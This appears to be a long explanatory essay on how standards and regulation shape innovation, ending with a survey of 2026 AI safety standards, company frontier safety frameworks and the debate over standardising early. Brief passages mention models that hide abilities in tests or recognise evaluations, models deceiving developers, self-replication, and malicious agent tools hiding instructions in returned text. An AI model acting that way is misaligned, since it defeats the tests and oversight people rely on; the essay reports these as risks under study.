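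The American system for regulating medical devices suits software badly because Congress designed it in 1976 for physical products. Makers have to file a new submission when they significantly change a device, but software makers revise their products constantly. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot that assessed a company's development practices so that it could review each product more lightly. It ended the pilot in September 2022, partly because existing law did not give it the powers the approach needed. A regulator can therefore lack the legal power to replace a rule that it knows no longer fits.

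Stern's 2022 paper applies the earlier findings to devices that use AI. The sample covers 30,294 moderate-risk devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and September 2022, of which 303 mentioned AI techniques in their public summaries. Of these 303, 47% came from American addresses, compared with 66% of the whole sample, and about 60% came from privately held firms. Such firms tend to know less about the FDA than large American companies, so Stern expects unclear rules to discourage them most.

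### Quality routines and familiar inventions

ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001, does not forbid any technology, so it might seem harmless to invention.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes a 2002 paper in which Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested this in the American photography and paint industries. They followed firms from 1980 to 1999, when photography was moving from film to digital and paint makers were mainly cutting costs and solvents. For each firm, they counted ISO 9000 certificates and patents, and measured how much each patent built on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents. For example, if a patent drew on ten earlier inventions and the firm had already used eight of them, it would count as 80% familiar.

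As photography firms collected more certificates, they filed significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to them. Patents with up to about 40% familiar knowledge also became less common, while those with 80% or more became more common. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker.

Benner argues that managers put their effort where they can measure results, and progress on a product that does not exist yet is hard to measure. A firm that applies quality management to its patent department may count patents and get more of them, but less important ones.

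The study does not prove that certification caused the shift, because pressure to cut costs might lead a film maker both to seek certificates and to drop its riskier research. It also covers only two industries. But its result matches the British survey, in which manufacturers that relied on standards sold fewer radically new products, even though the two studies used different data and different measures of innovation.

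The shift towards familiar knowledge may have suited paint makers, whose technology was changing slowly. Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management*, argue that such routines benefit organisations in stable conditions but are inconsistent with anything beyond incremental innovation. They recommend shielding exploratory work from the routines. That is easier for a paint maker, whose factory is separate from its laboratory, than for a company where the safety standard covers the research process.

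### Building codes and new techniques

American towns long set their own rules for house building, so the same technique could be legal in one town and illegal in the next. *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation* (Oster and Quigley, 1977) compared which jurisdictions allowed four building innovations in 1970, and when each had begun to allow them. The differences depended partly on the education of the chief building official, the strength of the unions and the size of local building firms. Safety rules should not depend on union strength, so these results suggest that the codes were partly protecting local interests.

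Listokin and Hattis (2005), in *Building Codes and Housing*, describe how some plumbers fought to keep plastic pipe out of the codes because it was cheaper and easier to install than metal, which reduced what they could charge. Some towns banned plastic pipe and other techniques, such as factory-assembled plumbing and prefabricated metal chimneys. National model codes, which towns could adopt instead of writing their own, generally allowed these techniques, but many towns added their own bans or used an old edition.

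Building codes had a modest effect on house prices. Builders and commissions have claimed that codes raise costs by 1% to more than 200%, but the more rigorous studies found 5% or less. In one of these, the economist Eli Noam used a survey of 1,100 communities and 14 innovations to estimate that houses cost about 4.9% more under a code that banned all 14 than under an average one.

Prices show what the banned techniques would have saved, but not what firms never developed because they would have needed approval town by town. Factory-built houses give an idea of that loss. In a survey in the late 1960s, manufacturers said their main obstacle was the variety of local codes. In 1976 a single federal code replaced the local ones for these houses, and by the late 1990s the two largest producers were each building 60,000 a year. The common safety standard helped by giving producers one large market,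 as a common phone standard does for equipment makers.

Local officials and home buyers were both obstacles to new building techniques. *Innovation in residential construction* traced 14 important housing innovations and challenged the industry's reputation for slowness. It also found that buyers' traditional tastes had led builders to avoid new technology or disguise it.

Slow approval can also be right. Some people argue that building codes accepted one cheap insulated cladding system too soon, and that failures and lawsuits followed. Judgements about which rules are excessive may look wrong later. For example, a 1978 study counted home smoke detectors as an unnecessary requirement.

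### Password rules

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted password advice for federal agencies, which NIST published in June 2004. Burr wanted to study real passwords, but NIST administrators refused on privacy grounds, so he relied largely on older documents and on estimates of how predictable written English is.

The advice included a formula for a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character was worth 4 bits, each of the next seven 2 bits, and each of the next twelve 1.5 bits. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 bits.

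| Password | Strength under the formula | Guesses implied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 characters, no rules | 18 bits | 262,144 |
| 8 characters with capitals and non-letters | 24 bits | about 17 million |
| 12 characters, no rules | 24 bits | about 17 million |
| 16 characters, no rules | 30 bits | about 1 billion |

So even under this formula, four extra characters were worth as much as the mix of character types. The guidance also limited an attacker's chance of success over a password's lifetime, so regular changes looked useful because they shortened that lifetime. Organisations far outside government turned these ideas into fixed rules that required eight characters, a capital, a digit, a symbol and a new password every 90 days.

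Researchers could test the rules once large sets of real passwords became available. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues tested the formula on leaked passwords, including 32 million from the company RockYou, and found it a poor guide to how easily an attacker could guess them. People met the rules in predictable ways, such as putting a capital at the start and a 1 at the end. That year Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 old accounts at a university that required a new password every three months. Someone who knew a user's earlier password could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of the accounts, because people changed only a character or two.

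NIST's 2011 and 2013 editions kept the formula. In June 2017 NIST reversed its advice, telling agencies not to require mixtures of characters or regular password changes, and to compare new passwords with lists of common and stolen ones. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that year, "Much of what I did I now regret." The 2025 edition prohibits agencies from requiring either character mixtures or regular changes.

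The old password rules stayed in use after the reversal because many other documents already included them. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops must meet to accept cards, required password changes every 90 days, and its 2022 version kept that requirement for some accounts that rely on a password alone. Microsoft removed regular password changes from its recommended Windows settings only in 2019. Princeton researchers found in 2022 that nearly half of 120 leading websites still required specific character types in passwords.

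Auditors and administrators also had reasons to keep the old rules. An auditor can check in a minute whether a system requires a symbol in passwords, but checking whether the passwords are hard to guess takes research. An administrator who relaxes a familiar rule may be blamed for the next break-in, and the users inconvenienced every day have no say. The rules kept a poor practice in use for at least seven years after researchers had shown its weakness, though they did not stop anyone from inventing better ways to log in.

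### Headlamp rules

American headlamp design went unchanged for longer, and in that case the law did keep new products off the market. In 1940 the states settled on one design, a sealed glass unit seven inches across, with two on each car. It improved on older lamps, which grew dim as moisture and dirt got into the reflector. Replacing a sealed unit gave the driver a new lens, reflector and filament together, and any garage could stock the part.

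In the late 1950s the states also allowed a system of four smaller lamps, and in 1968 a federal safety standard made the sealed unit a national requirement. European firms had already introduced the brighter halogen bulb in 1962, and from 1967 Citroën sold a car whose headlamps turned with the steering. The American version had fixed lamps. Halogen reached American headlamps only in the late 1970s, inside sealed units.

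The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, changed the rule in 1983, after Ford asked in 1981 for permission to fit lamps with replaceable bulbs, shaped to the body of the car. The new lamps appeared on the 1984 Lincoln Mark VII. The old rule had lasted partly because it still worked well for spare parts, which gave it something like an installed base. It also limited the evidence against it, since nobody could sell a rival lamp to American drivers and show that it was safe.

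Much the same happened with adaptive beams, which use a camera to find other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers, keeping the rest of the road brightly lit. Carmakers were selling them in Europe by the early 2010s. By then the American standard no longer prescribed one lamp. It set brightness limits at fixed points, which resembled a performance standard, but adaptive beams could not pass because it assumed that every car had one low beam and one high beam, and they were neither.

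Toyota asked NHTSA to change its headlamp rule in 2013. The agency proposed a new one in October 2018. In November 2021 Congress ordered it to finish, and it did so in February 2022. Part of the delay was justified. Glare harms other drivers rather than the person who bought the lamp, and American law requires objective tests, so the agency had to work out how to measure glare from a beam that keeps changing shape. But Europe had solved a similar problem years earlier. The American limits also differ from the European ones, so carmakers could not simply use the lamps they were already selling abroad.

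### Demanding rules that leave the method open

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could lead firms to innovate. Meyers and de Streel (2026) review the evidence in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, published in September by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. They find reasonable support for the claims that regulation steers the direction of invention and prompts some inventions that would not otherwise happen. The evidence on whether it makes firms more productive overall is more disputed. Amazon and Microsoft, which are members of the centre and have an interest in flexible rules, gave the project support or input.

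Studies often find that innovation rises with a rule's strictness up to a point and then falls. To see why, suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A £2 million filter would remove 30 tonnes. A £5 million research project would have a 60% chance of producing a new process that removes 80 tonnes and saves £1 million. Closing the factory would cost £12 million. A rule requiring a 30-tonne cut would lead the factory to buy the filter, a rule requiring 80 tonnes would make the research worth trying, and a rule requiring all 100 tonnes would force it to close.

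| Tonnes allowed | Cheapest response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Buy the filter | £2 million |
| 30 | Do the research, and close if it fails | £9.2 million |
| 10 | Close | £12 million |

Only the middle limit leads the firm to do research. Under the loosest limit, the firm already has a cheaper option, and under the strictest, even successful research would not be enough. Regulators usually do not know these costs, and firms have a reason to exaggerate them.

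Meyers and de Streel conclude that flexibility is among the most important features of a rule that encourages innovation. Their main example is carbon pricing, which needs detailed rules for measuring emissions but lets firms decide how to reduce them. Cleaner technologies were already emerging when carbon prices took effect. Without such alternatives, they argue, the price would have acted mostly as a tax.

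Sulphur pollution rules for American power stations allow a more direct comparison. From the late 1970s, new coal plants had to remove up to 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing scrubbers to clean the exhaust gas. The 1990 Clean Air Act replaced this rule with tradable permits, so each extra tonne a plant removed was worth money. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2003) found that inventions under the old rule made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, while later inventions improved removal. Total scrubber patenting had peaked before permit trading began, so the flexible rule led to more useful inventions without increasing their number.

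A standard can leave the method open only if somebody can measure the result. Volkswagen met limits on diesel emissions with software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust fully only during the test. In 2004, NIST could not measure how easily attackers would guess real passwords, so it gave passwords credit for following set rules about their composition. Leaked passwords later allowed researchers to measure this, and NIST could then change its approach.

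The environmental evidence is hard to apply elsewhere mainly because privacy and security are harder to measure than carbon emissions. Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether Porter's argument holds for digital rules. European lawmakers hoped that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, would create a strong European industry in privacy technology, but the United States now leads that field. The German survey also gives reason for caution, since regulation was associated with lower innovation efficiency in uncertain markets.

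Rules that require approval before sale can narrow research even when they do not prescribe a method. Meyers and de Streel cite an argument by Pierre Larouche and Yingchao Yu that firms will concentrate on inventions likely to pass the tests, and so favour small improvements whose safety is easier to prove. Approval also takes longer for the first medical device in a category than for later ones, which is consistent with this argument.

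A flexible rule also leaves firms unsure whether they have complied, so they ask for guidance. Meyers and de Streel report that EU guidance on digital rules is often very detailed, and that firms, and tacitly some regulators, treat it as the only safe way to comply. The flexible rule then works like a design standard. Meyers and de Streel propose that guidance should instead be a *safe harbour*, so that firms that follow it can be sure they comply, and firms that choose another method are not presumed to have broken the law.

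## AI safety standards in 2026 and how settled the practices are

Most AI safety standards that exist or are close to publication describe how a company should organise itself. Few contain a test, and none of the published standards in the table sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Standard | Who writes it | Kind | Force | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
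| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | International standards bodies | Procedure | Voluntary; auditors can certify it | Published in 2023 |
| EN 18286, on quality management | European standards bodies | Procedure | Gives a legal presumption of compliance | In force since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, on risk management | European standards bodies | Procedure | None yet | Draft |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts appointed by the European Commission | Mostly procedure | Voluntary; no legal presumption | Published in 2025 |
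| Guides to benchmarks and "uplift" studies | US government (NIST) | Test methods | Voluntary | Drafts published in 2026 |
| Tests of models' hacking ability | White House | Tests | Voluntary | Final but unpublished |
| Minimum internal standards under the White House accord | Each of six companies | Procedures and technical controls | Voluntary | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | AI companies, now through foundations | Interoperability | Commercial pressure | In use, often revised |

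### Management standards and Europe's delays

ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI roughly what ISO 9001 does for quality. It requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Like the bakery's ISO 9001 certificate, this shows that the company has a process but doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

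The certificate also does little to help a company comply with the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law whose most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality system the Act requires, so the Commission ordered a new standard.

That order was one of ten that the Commission gave the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covering risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and five other areas. If the Commission then lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means an authority that thinks the company is breaking the law has to prove it.

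The European standards for the AI Act are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the first standard with legal effect, EN 18286, applied from 14 October 2026. That was 41 months after the request, and standards for the other nine areas requested were still in progress.

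The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Its stated reasons include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

EN 18286 is a procedural standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life, and says it supports compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers quality management.

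According to the catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, the draft risk-management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two banks that use AI to screen loan applicants could both comply, even if one accepted wrong refusals in 2% of cases and the other in 5%. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, lists publication for 30 March 2027.

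In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to develop standards faster. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they asked for small drafting groups of already active experts and allowed a draft to skip its final vote if national members had backed it at the earlier consultation, known as the enquiry. Comments on such a draft wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company could therefore get a legal presumption of conformity by following a text with known faults that the committee had put off fixing. That is tolerable if the revision comes quickly, and the committee did promise to start on it immediately after publication.

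Small groups also make it harder for outsiders to see who is writing the rules. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint about the two bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

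AI standards are not unusually slow for Europe. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let companies use interim drafts to support a claim of compliance.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards covering general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It points companies to a code of practice instead, and the amending regulation confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, define their own tiers of severe risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

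Even the organisational parts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI needed interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals mostly with one requirement because it needs the most clarification. Under this requirement, a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The report ends with a detailed checklist, which companies will probably treat as the rule, as with the EU guidance that Meyers and de Streel studied.

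### What the US government is writing

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. At the signing of the White House accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

NIST, the agency behind the password rules, has concentrated on how to test models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide to running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. It said consistent practices for making such tests valid and repeatable were "only beginning to emerge". In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* opened a second draft for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's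 term for AI.) *Uplift* is how much better people do with AI than without it. To measure it, a researcher might give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory procedure.

NIST is also building its own tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models on data that only it holds. Private data matters because a model can score well on public questions by having seen the answers in training.

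Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability in August 2026. The White House then did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If nobody outside can read the framework, other companies cannot follow it and researchers cannot check its methods, so it would lack the main features that make a standard useful to an industry, although secrecy can make sense for test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to trust institutions on high-stakes AI without verifiable evidence.

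The newest American commitments come from the accord itself, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company must do:

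- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Each of the six companies will have its own internal standards unless they choose to coordinate. An auditor can check whether OpenAI met its own minimum, but can't use the result to compare OpenAI with Google. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, a later committee could compare the controls that companies have written down.

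### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, such as booking travel or fixing software, and they need to connect to other programs. The standards for these connections are interoperability standards, so the evidence on phones and the internet applies to them much more directly than to anything discussed above.

The most widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without the protocol, but takes 110 with it, one for each application and each tool. OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, adopted it within months. Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Both protocols now belong to foundations under the Linux Foundation, which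 hosts shared software projects, so no single AI company controls them.

No law requires anyone to use either protocol. Developers use them because the tools they want already do, which is a network effect. The companies revise the protocols quickly. The March 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol let a program bundle several requests into one message, and the June edition removed this feature. The first edition had no rules on how a tool checks whether an agent is allowed to use it. The March edition added some, and the June edition changed them.

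That gap shows that the protocols have safety problems even though they are not safety standards. A protocol that can connect an agent to any tool can also connect it to a malicious one, which might hide instructions in the text it returns. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, therefore combines support for protocols that industry and open-source developers write with research on agents' security and identity. Simcoe's finding that security spans the internet's layers suggests that it will be hard to add later as a separate part.

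### How company frameworks have changed

Agent protocols at least have a working text that anyone can test. For severe risks from the most capable models, the closest thing to established practice is the *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy for assessing and limiting such risks. The first came out in 2023. A committee writing a standard from existing practice would start with these frameworks, so how much they have changed is a fair measure of how settled the practice is.

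| Framework | First version | Added later | Dropped or loosened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | September 2023 | Separate thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research (2024–25); regular risk reports (2026) | Self-replication as an automatic trigger (2024); the promise to pause (2026) |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | December 2023 | Research on newer risks, such as models that hide their abilities in tests (2025) | Persuasion as a tracked risk; two of the four risk levels (2025) |
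| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | May 2024 | Models that might deceive their developers, and harmful manipulation (2025) | Self-replication as a threshold of its own (2025) |

All three companies have kept the basic design. They name dangerous capabilities, test for them, and require stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. They have also kept biological weapons and the automation of AI research on their lists. They came to agree on these points without a standards body.

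AI companies disagree about much of the rest, and sometimes they move in opposite directions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 and left it to its ordinary usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which overlaps with much of what OpenAI had removed. A standards committee that copied OpenAI's original list would have required tests that OpenAI soon stopped treating as central. If it had copied the revised list, it would have left out a risk that Google considered severe.

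Self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep running, is a different case, because all three companies changed their minds in the same direction. In 2023 Anthropic treated it as a sign that a model needed stricter safeguards. Its 2024 policy made it a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, and by 2025 OpenAI had placed it among its research topics. An early standard would have locked in a trigger that they later dropped.

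The first versions also set different intervals for testing, based on growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. No company had evidence that its interval was the right one.

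The most important change is in what companies commit to do when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause training in that case. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with a plan for what Anthropic would do alone and a separate list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe. OpenAI's 2025 policy likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies were worried about the same problem that faced the maker of the gas heater with a good shut-off valve.

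In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it released the first model to which the requirement applied. The timing was convenient, though the change may have been a sensible correction of a requirement the company could not meet. A company that writes its own standard can make such a change alone, whereas one that follows a committee's standard has to persuade others first.

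Anthropic published at least five versions of its safety policy in 29 months. That is faster than the mobile industry releases new versions of its standards, and the changes were more fundamental than revisions to a stable design. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework of this kind, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

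### How quickly a test goes out of date

Applying a threshold requires a test, and tests of AI models become outdated. Cybench, released by Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford in August 2024, is a good example because it measures hacking ability, which safety frameworks cover. Its 40 tasks come from professional hacking competitions, and each requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. The hardest had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The best model at launch solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without help.

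In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of the tasks. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic gave its model up to 30 attempts at each task. But after 18 months, the test no longer separated strong models from stronger ones.

If a committee had written in 2024 that any model solving more than half of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench needs extra safeguards, the rule would have been useful for perhaps a year. After that, it would have applied to every leading model, including some far more dangerous than others, and the committee would have needed a new test. Europe's first harmonised AI standard took more than twice as long to arrive as Cybench took to stop distinguishing between leading models. A standard can avoid this problem by describing how to choose a test, as NIST's draft guides roughly do, but then two companies can choose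 tests of very different difficulty.

Some doubts about tests would remain even if the scores never reached 100%. NIST lists open questions about whether tests measure what people claim they do. For instance, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems is not the same as mathematical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Products such as fire doors cannot detect a test, but Volkswagen's diesel software could, and regulators took years to discover this.

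### How the frameworks compare with international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares company frameworks with international risk-management standards and treats the two as complementary. The international standards have a better-developed general process for defining scope, setting risk criteria, assigning roles and reviewing work. The company frameworks contain what the general standards lack, such as capability thresholds and commitments tied to them. A committee could therefore adopt the general process with some confidence, since other industries have used it for years. The material from the company frameworks is specific to AI, and the companies keep rewriting it.

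## Whether to set AI safety standards early

AI companies keep rewriting their safety frameworks. Some writers take this as a reason to start work on common standards now, and others as a reason to wait. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. We can test both arguments against evidence from other industries, but only by analogy, and some of the analogies are poor.

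### The case for starting now

Safety practices usually begin at a few leading companies, and a standard can spread them to the others. *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk), made this argument for international standards. It also argued that standards could build trust between countries and between rival developers, who might otherwise race and neglect safety.

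Patent data give some support to the idea that standards help lagging firms catch up. In Bergeaud and colleagues' study, firms that had been behind began citing the leaders' patents about a year after a standard appeared, and later accounted for a growing share of new patents. But those firms were copying techniques that helped them sell products. A safety practice usually costs money and mostly protects other people, so publishing it may change little. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports interviews with 50 standards experts, who said that few companies had adopted the international AI standards. The paper contrasts this with the internet, where companies needed common standards for their products to work at all.

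Raising other companies' safety practices to the leaders' level also does little to reduce the risk from the leaders' own models, which are usually the most dangerous. It matters more once other developers can build similarly capable models.

Standards can also give auditors and new companies a starting point. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) points out that several companies often contribute to one AI product. A firm that sells a tool for sorting hospital patients may build it on another firm's model, which a third firm has adapted. Unless they rely on "the honor system", each needs an agreed way to check the others' work.

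The closest evidence is Stern's finding that medical devices won approval faster once the FDA had published guidance. The FDA probably wrote that guidance after learning from the first device of each kind, so the finding supports writing down what regulators have already learned, which may not be possible early on. It does not necessarily contradict a warning Yoo quotes from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that new and untested guardrails are more likely to raise uncertainty than lower it.

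Yoo's argument also applies only to harms that customers care about. A company that buys a model to answer emails wants it to be accurate, but has little reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

Some standards could be set before there is any agreement on which tests to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI auditing as immature and says developers test their models with very uneven rigour. It recommends that every test report record the version of the system, the test environment, the criteria for success and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities. Like a measurement standard, a reporting standard of this kind would help the inventor of a better test show that it is better.

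The argument for early drafting is similar in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes open drafts that researchers would revise as they learn. Early drafts would expose disagreements and leave a record of the arguments. If researchers waited, there might be too many different methods to organise. The paper compares this with software, where good coding habits outlast particular tools.

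Simcoe found that commercial interests slowed internet standards, which also favours an early start. AI is already big business, so a committee that starts today will face the commercial disputes that early internet engineers avoided, but waiting would probably make those disputes worse.

Early work also gives legislators a text to cite. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks would stop them from withdrawing information they now disclose voluntarily. But people who write laws and contracts copy existing text, including its faults. The payment card industry was still requiring regular password changes for some accounts in 2022, years after NIST had stopped recommending them.

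The most urgent reason to start early is that people may be harmed while experts are still learning. Safety standards can reduce harm. According to ANSI's *Meeting Report*, from a workshop on the effects of standards, the US consumer safety regulator found that incidents fell significantly after a standard for electric clothes dryers required them to contain fires. But dryer makers could study fires that had already happened. A committee that wants to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon has to act before the first such incident, so it must partly guess which measures will work. Letting companies experiment won't reliably reveal them, because users in Choi's model abandon technologies that disappoint them, and harm to strangers doesn't affect their choice.

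### The case for waiting

A committee that chooses a test before anyone knows how to measure the danger may choose a bad one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes testing the most capable models as more art than science. Results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's abilities, and the best approach can differ from one model to the next. The paper cites a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities, but this does not show that they agreed on how to test.

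In 2025 Anthropic argued against rigid government standards on the grounds that test methods go out of date within months. The company had an interest in avoiding such rules, but the Cybench hacking test was useful only for a short time, which supports its point. Less than a year later, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require large developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and have independent evaluators review their assessments. The proposal still left the choice of tests to the developers.

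When a product must pass a test before it can be sold, its maker also has a reason to design for the test instead of the result the test is meant to ensure. In the 1990s, American truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the engines passed, but that after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make them more responsive, which increased emissions. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million after the US Environmental Protection Agency sued them in 1998. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment over its diesel cars.

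These cases are a weak argument for waiting to set standards, because engineers already knew how to measure exhaust. The manufacturers could cheat because the test conditions were predictable. A mature AI test would have the same problem if models could recognise it.

Another worry is that compliance will replace research. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analyses more than 500 AI standards and warns that those built on set procedures can lead to box-ticking compliance. The studies of ISO 9000 certificates and British manufacturers are consistent with this worry, since firms that relied more on standards did less work that was radically new.

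However, those studies counted new products and patents, not new ways of making a product safe. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and a standard requires a test that occupies 20 of them. The company loses the new ideas those 20 would have produced, unless it hires 20 more researchers because of the rule. A company with no safety researchers has no such work to lose. The studies can't show which of these cases is most common.

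Leading firms may also write rules that suit themselves. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Large companies can also place experts on several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote at ISO. Some newer AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Yoo accepts that industry could capture the process but argues that government rules have the same weakness.

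The internet evidence fits this worry, because outside firms invented less in areas where commercial firms had written more of the standards. But part of that effect seems to come from patents, which are probably less important for safety procedures. The cost of compliance is a more likely problem. A required study that costs £1 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns £1 billion, but half the revenue of a company that earns £2 million. Anthropic's 2026 proposal addresses this by exempting smaller developers, covering only those that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Large companies can also make a standard too weak, which patent studies would not detect.

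The argument best supported by evidence from other industries is that law changes slowly. American headlamp rules kept better lamps off the road for years. Much of the delay came from the procedure for changing a rule, which would be just as slow for software. Schuett and colleagues note that legislation usually takes longest to update and that voluntary standards can also be slow. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Yoo proposes keeping standards out of the law so that they can evolve, but developers can then ignore them.

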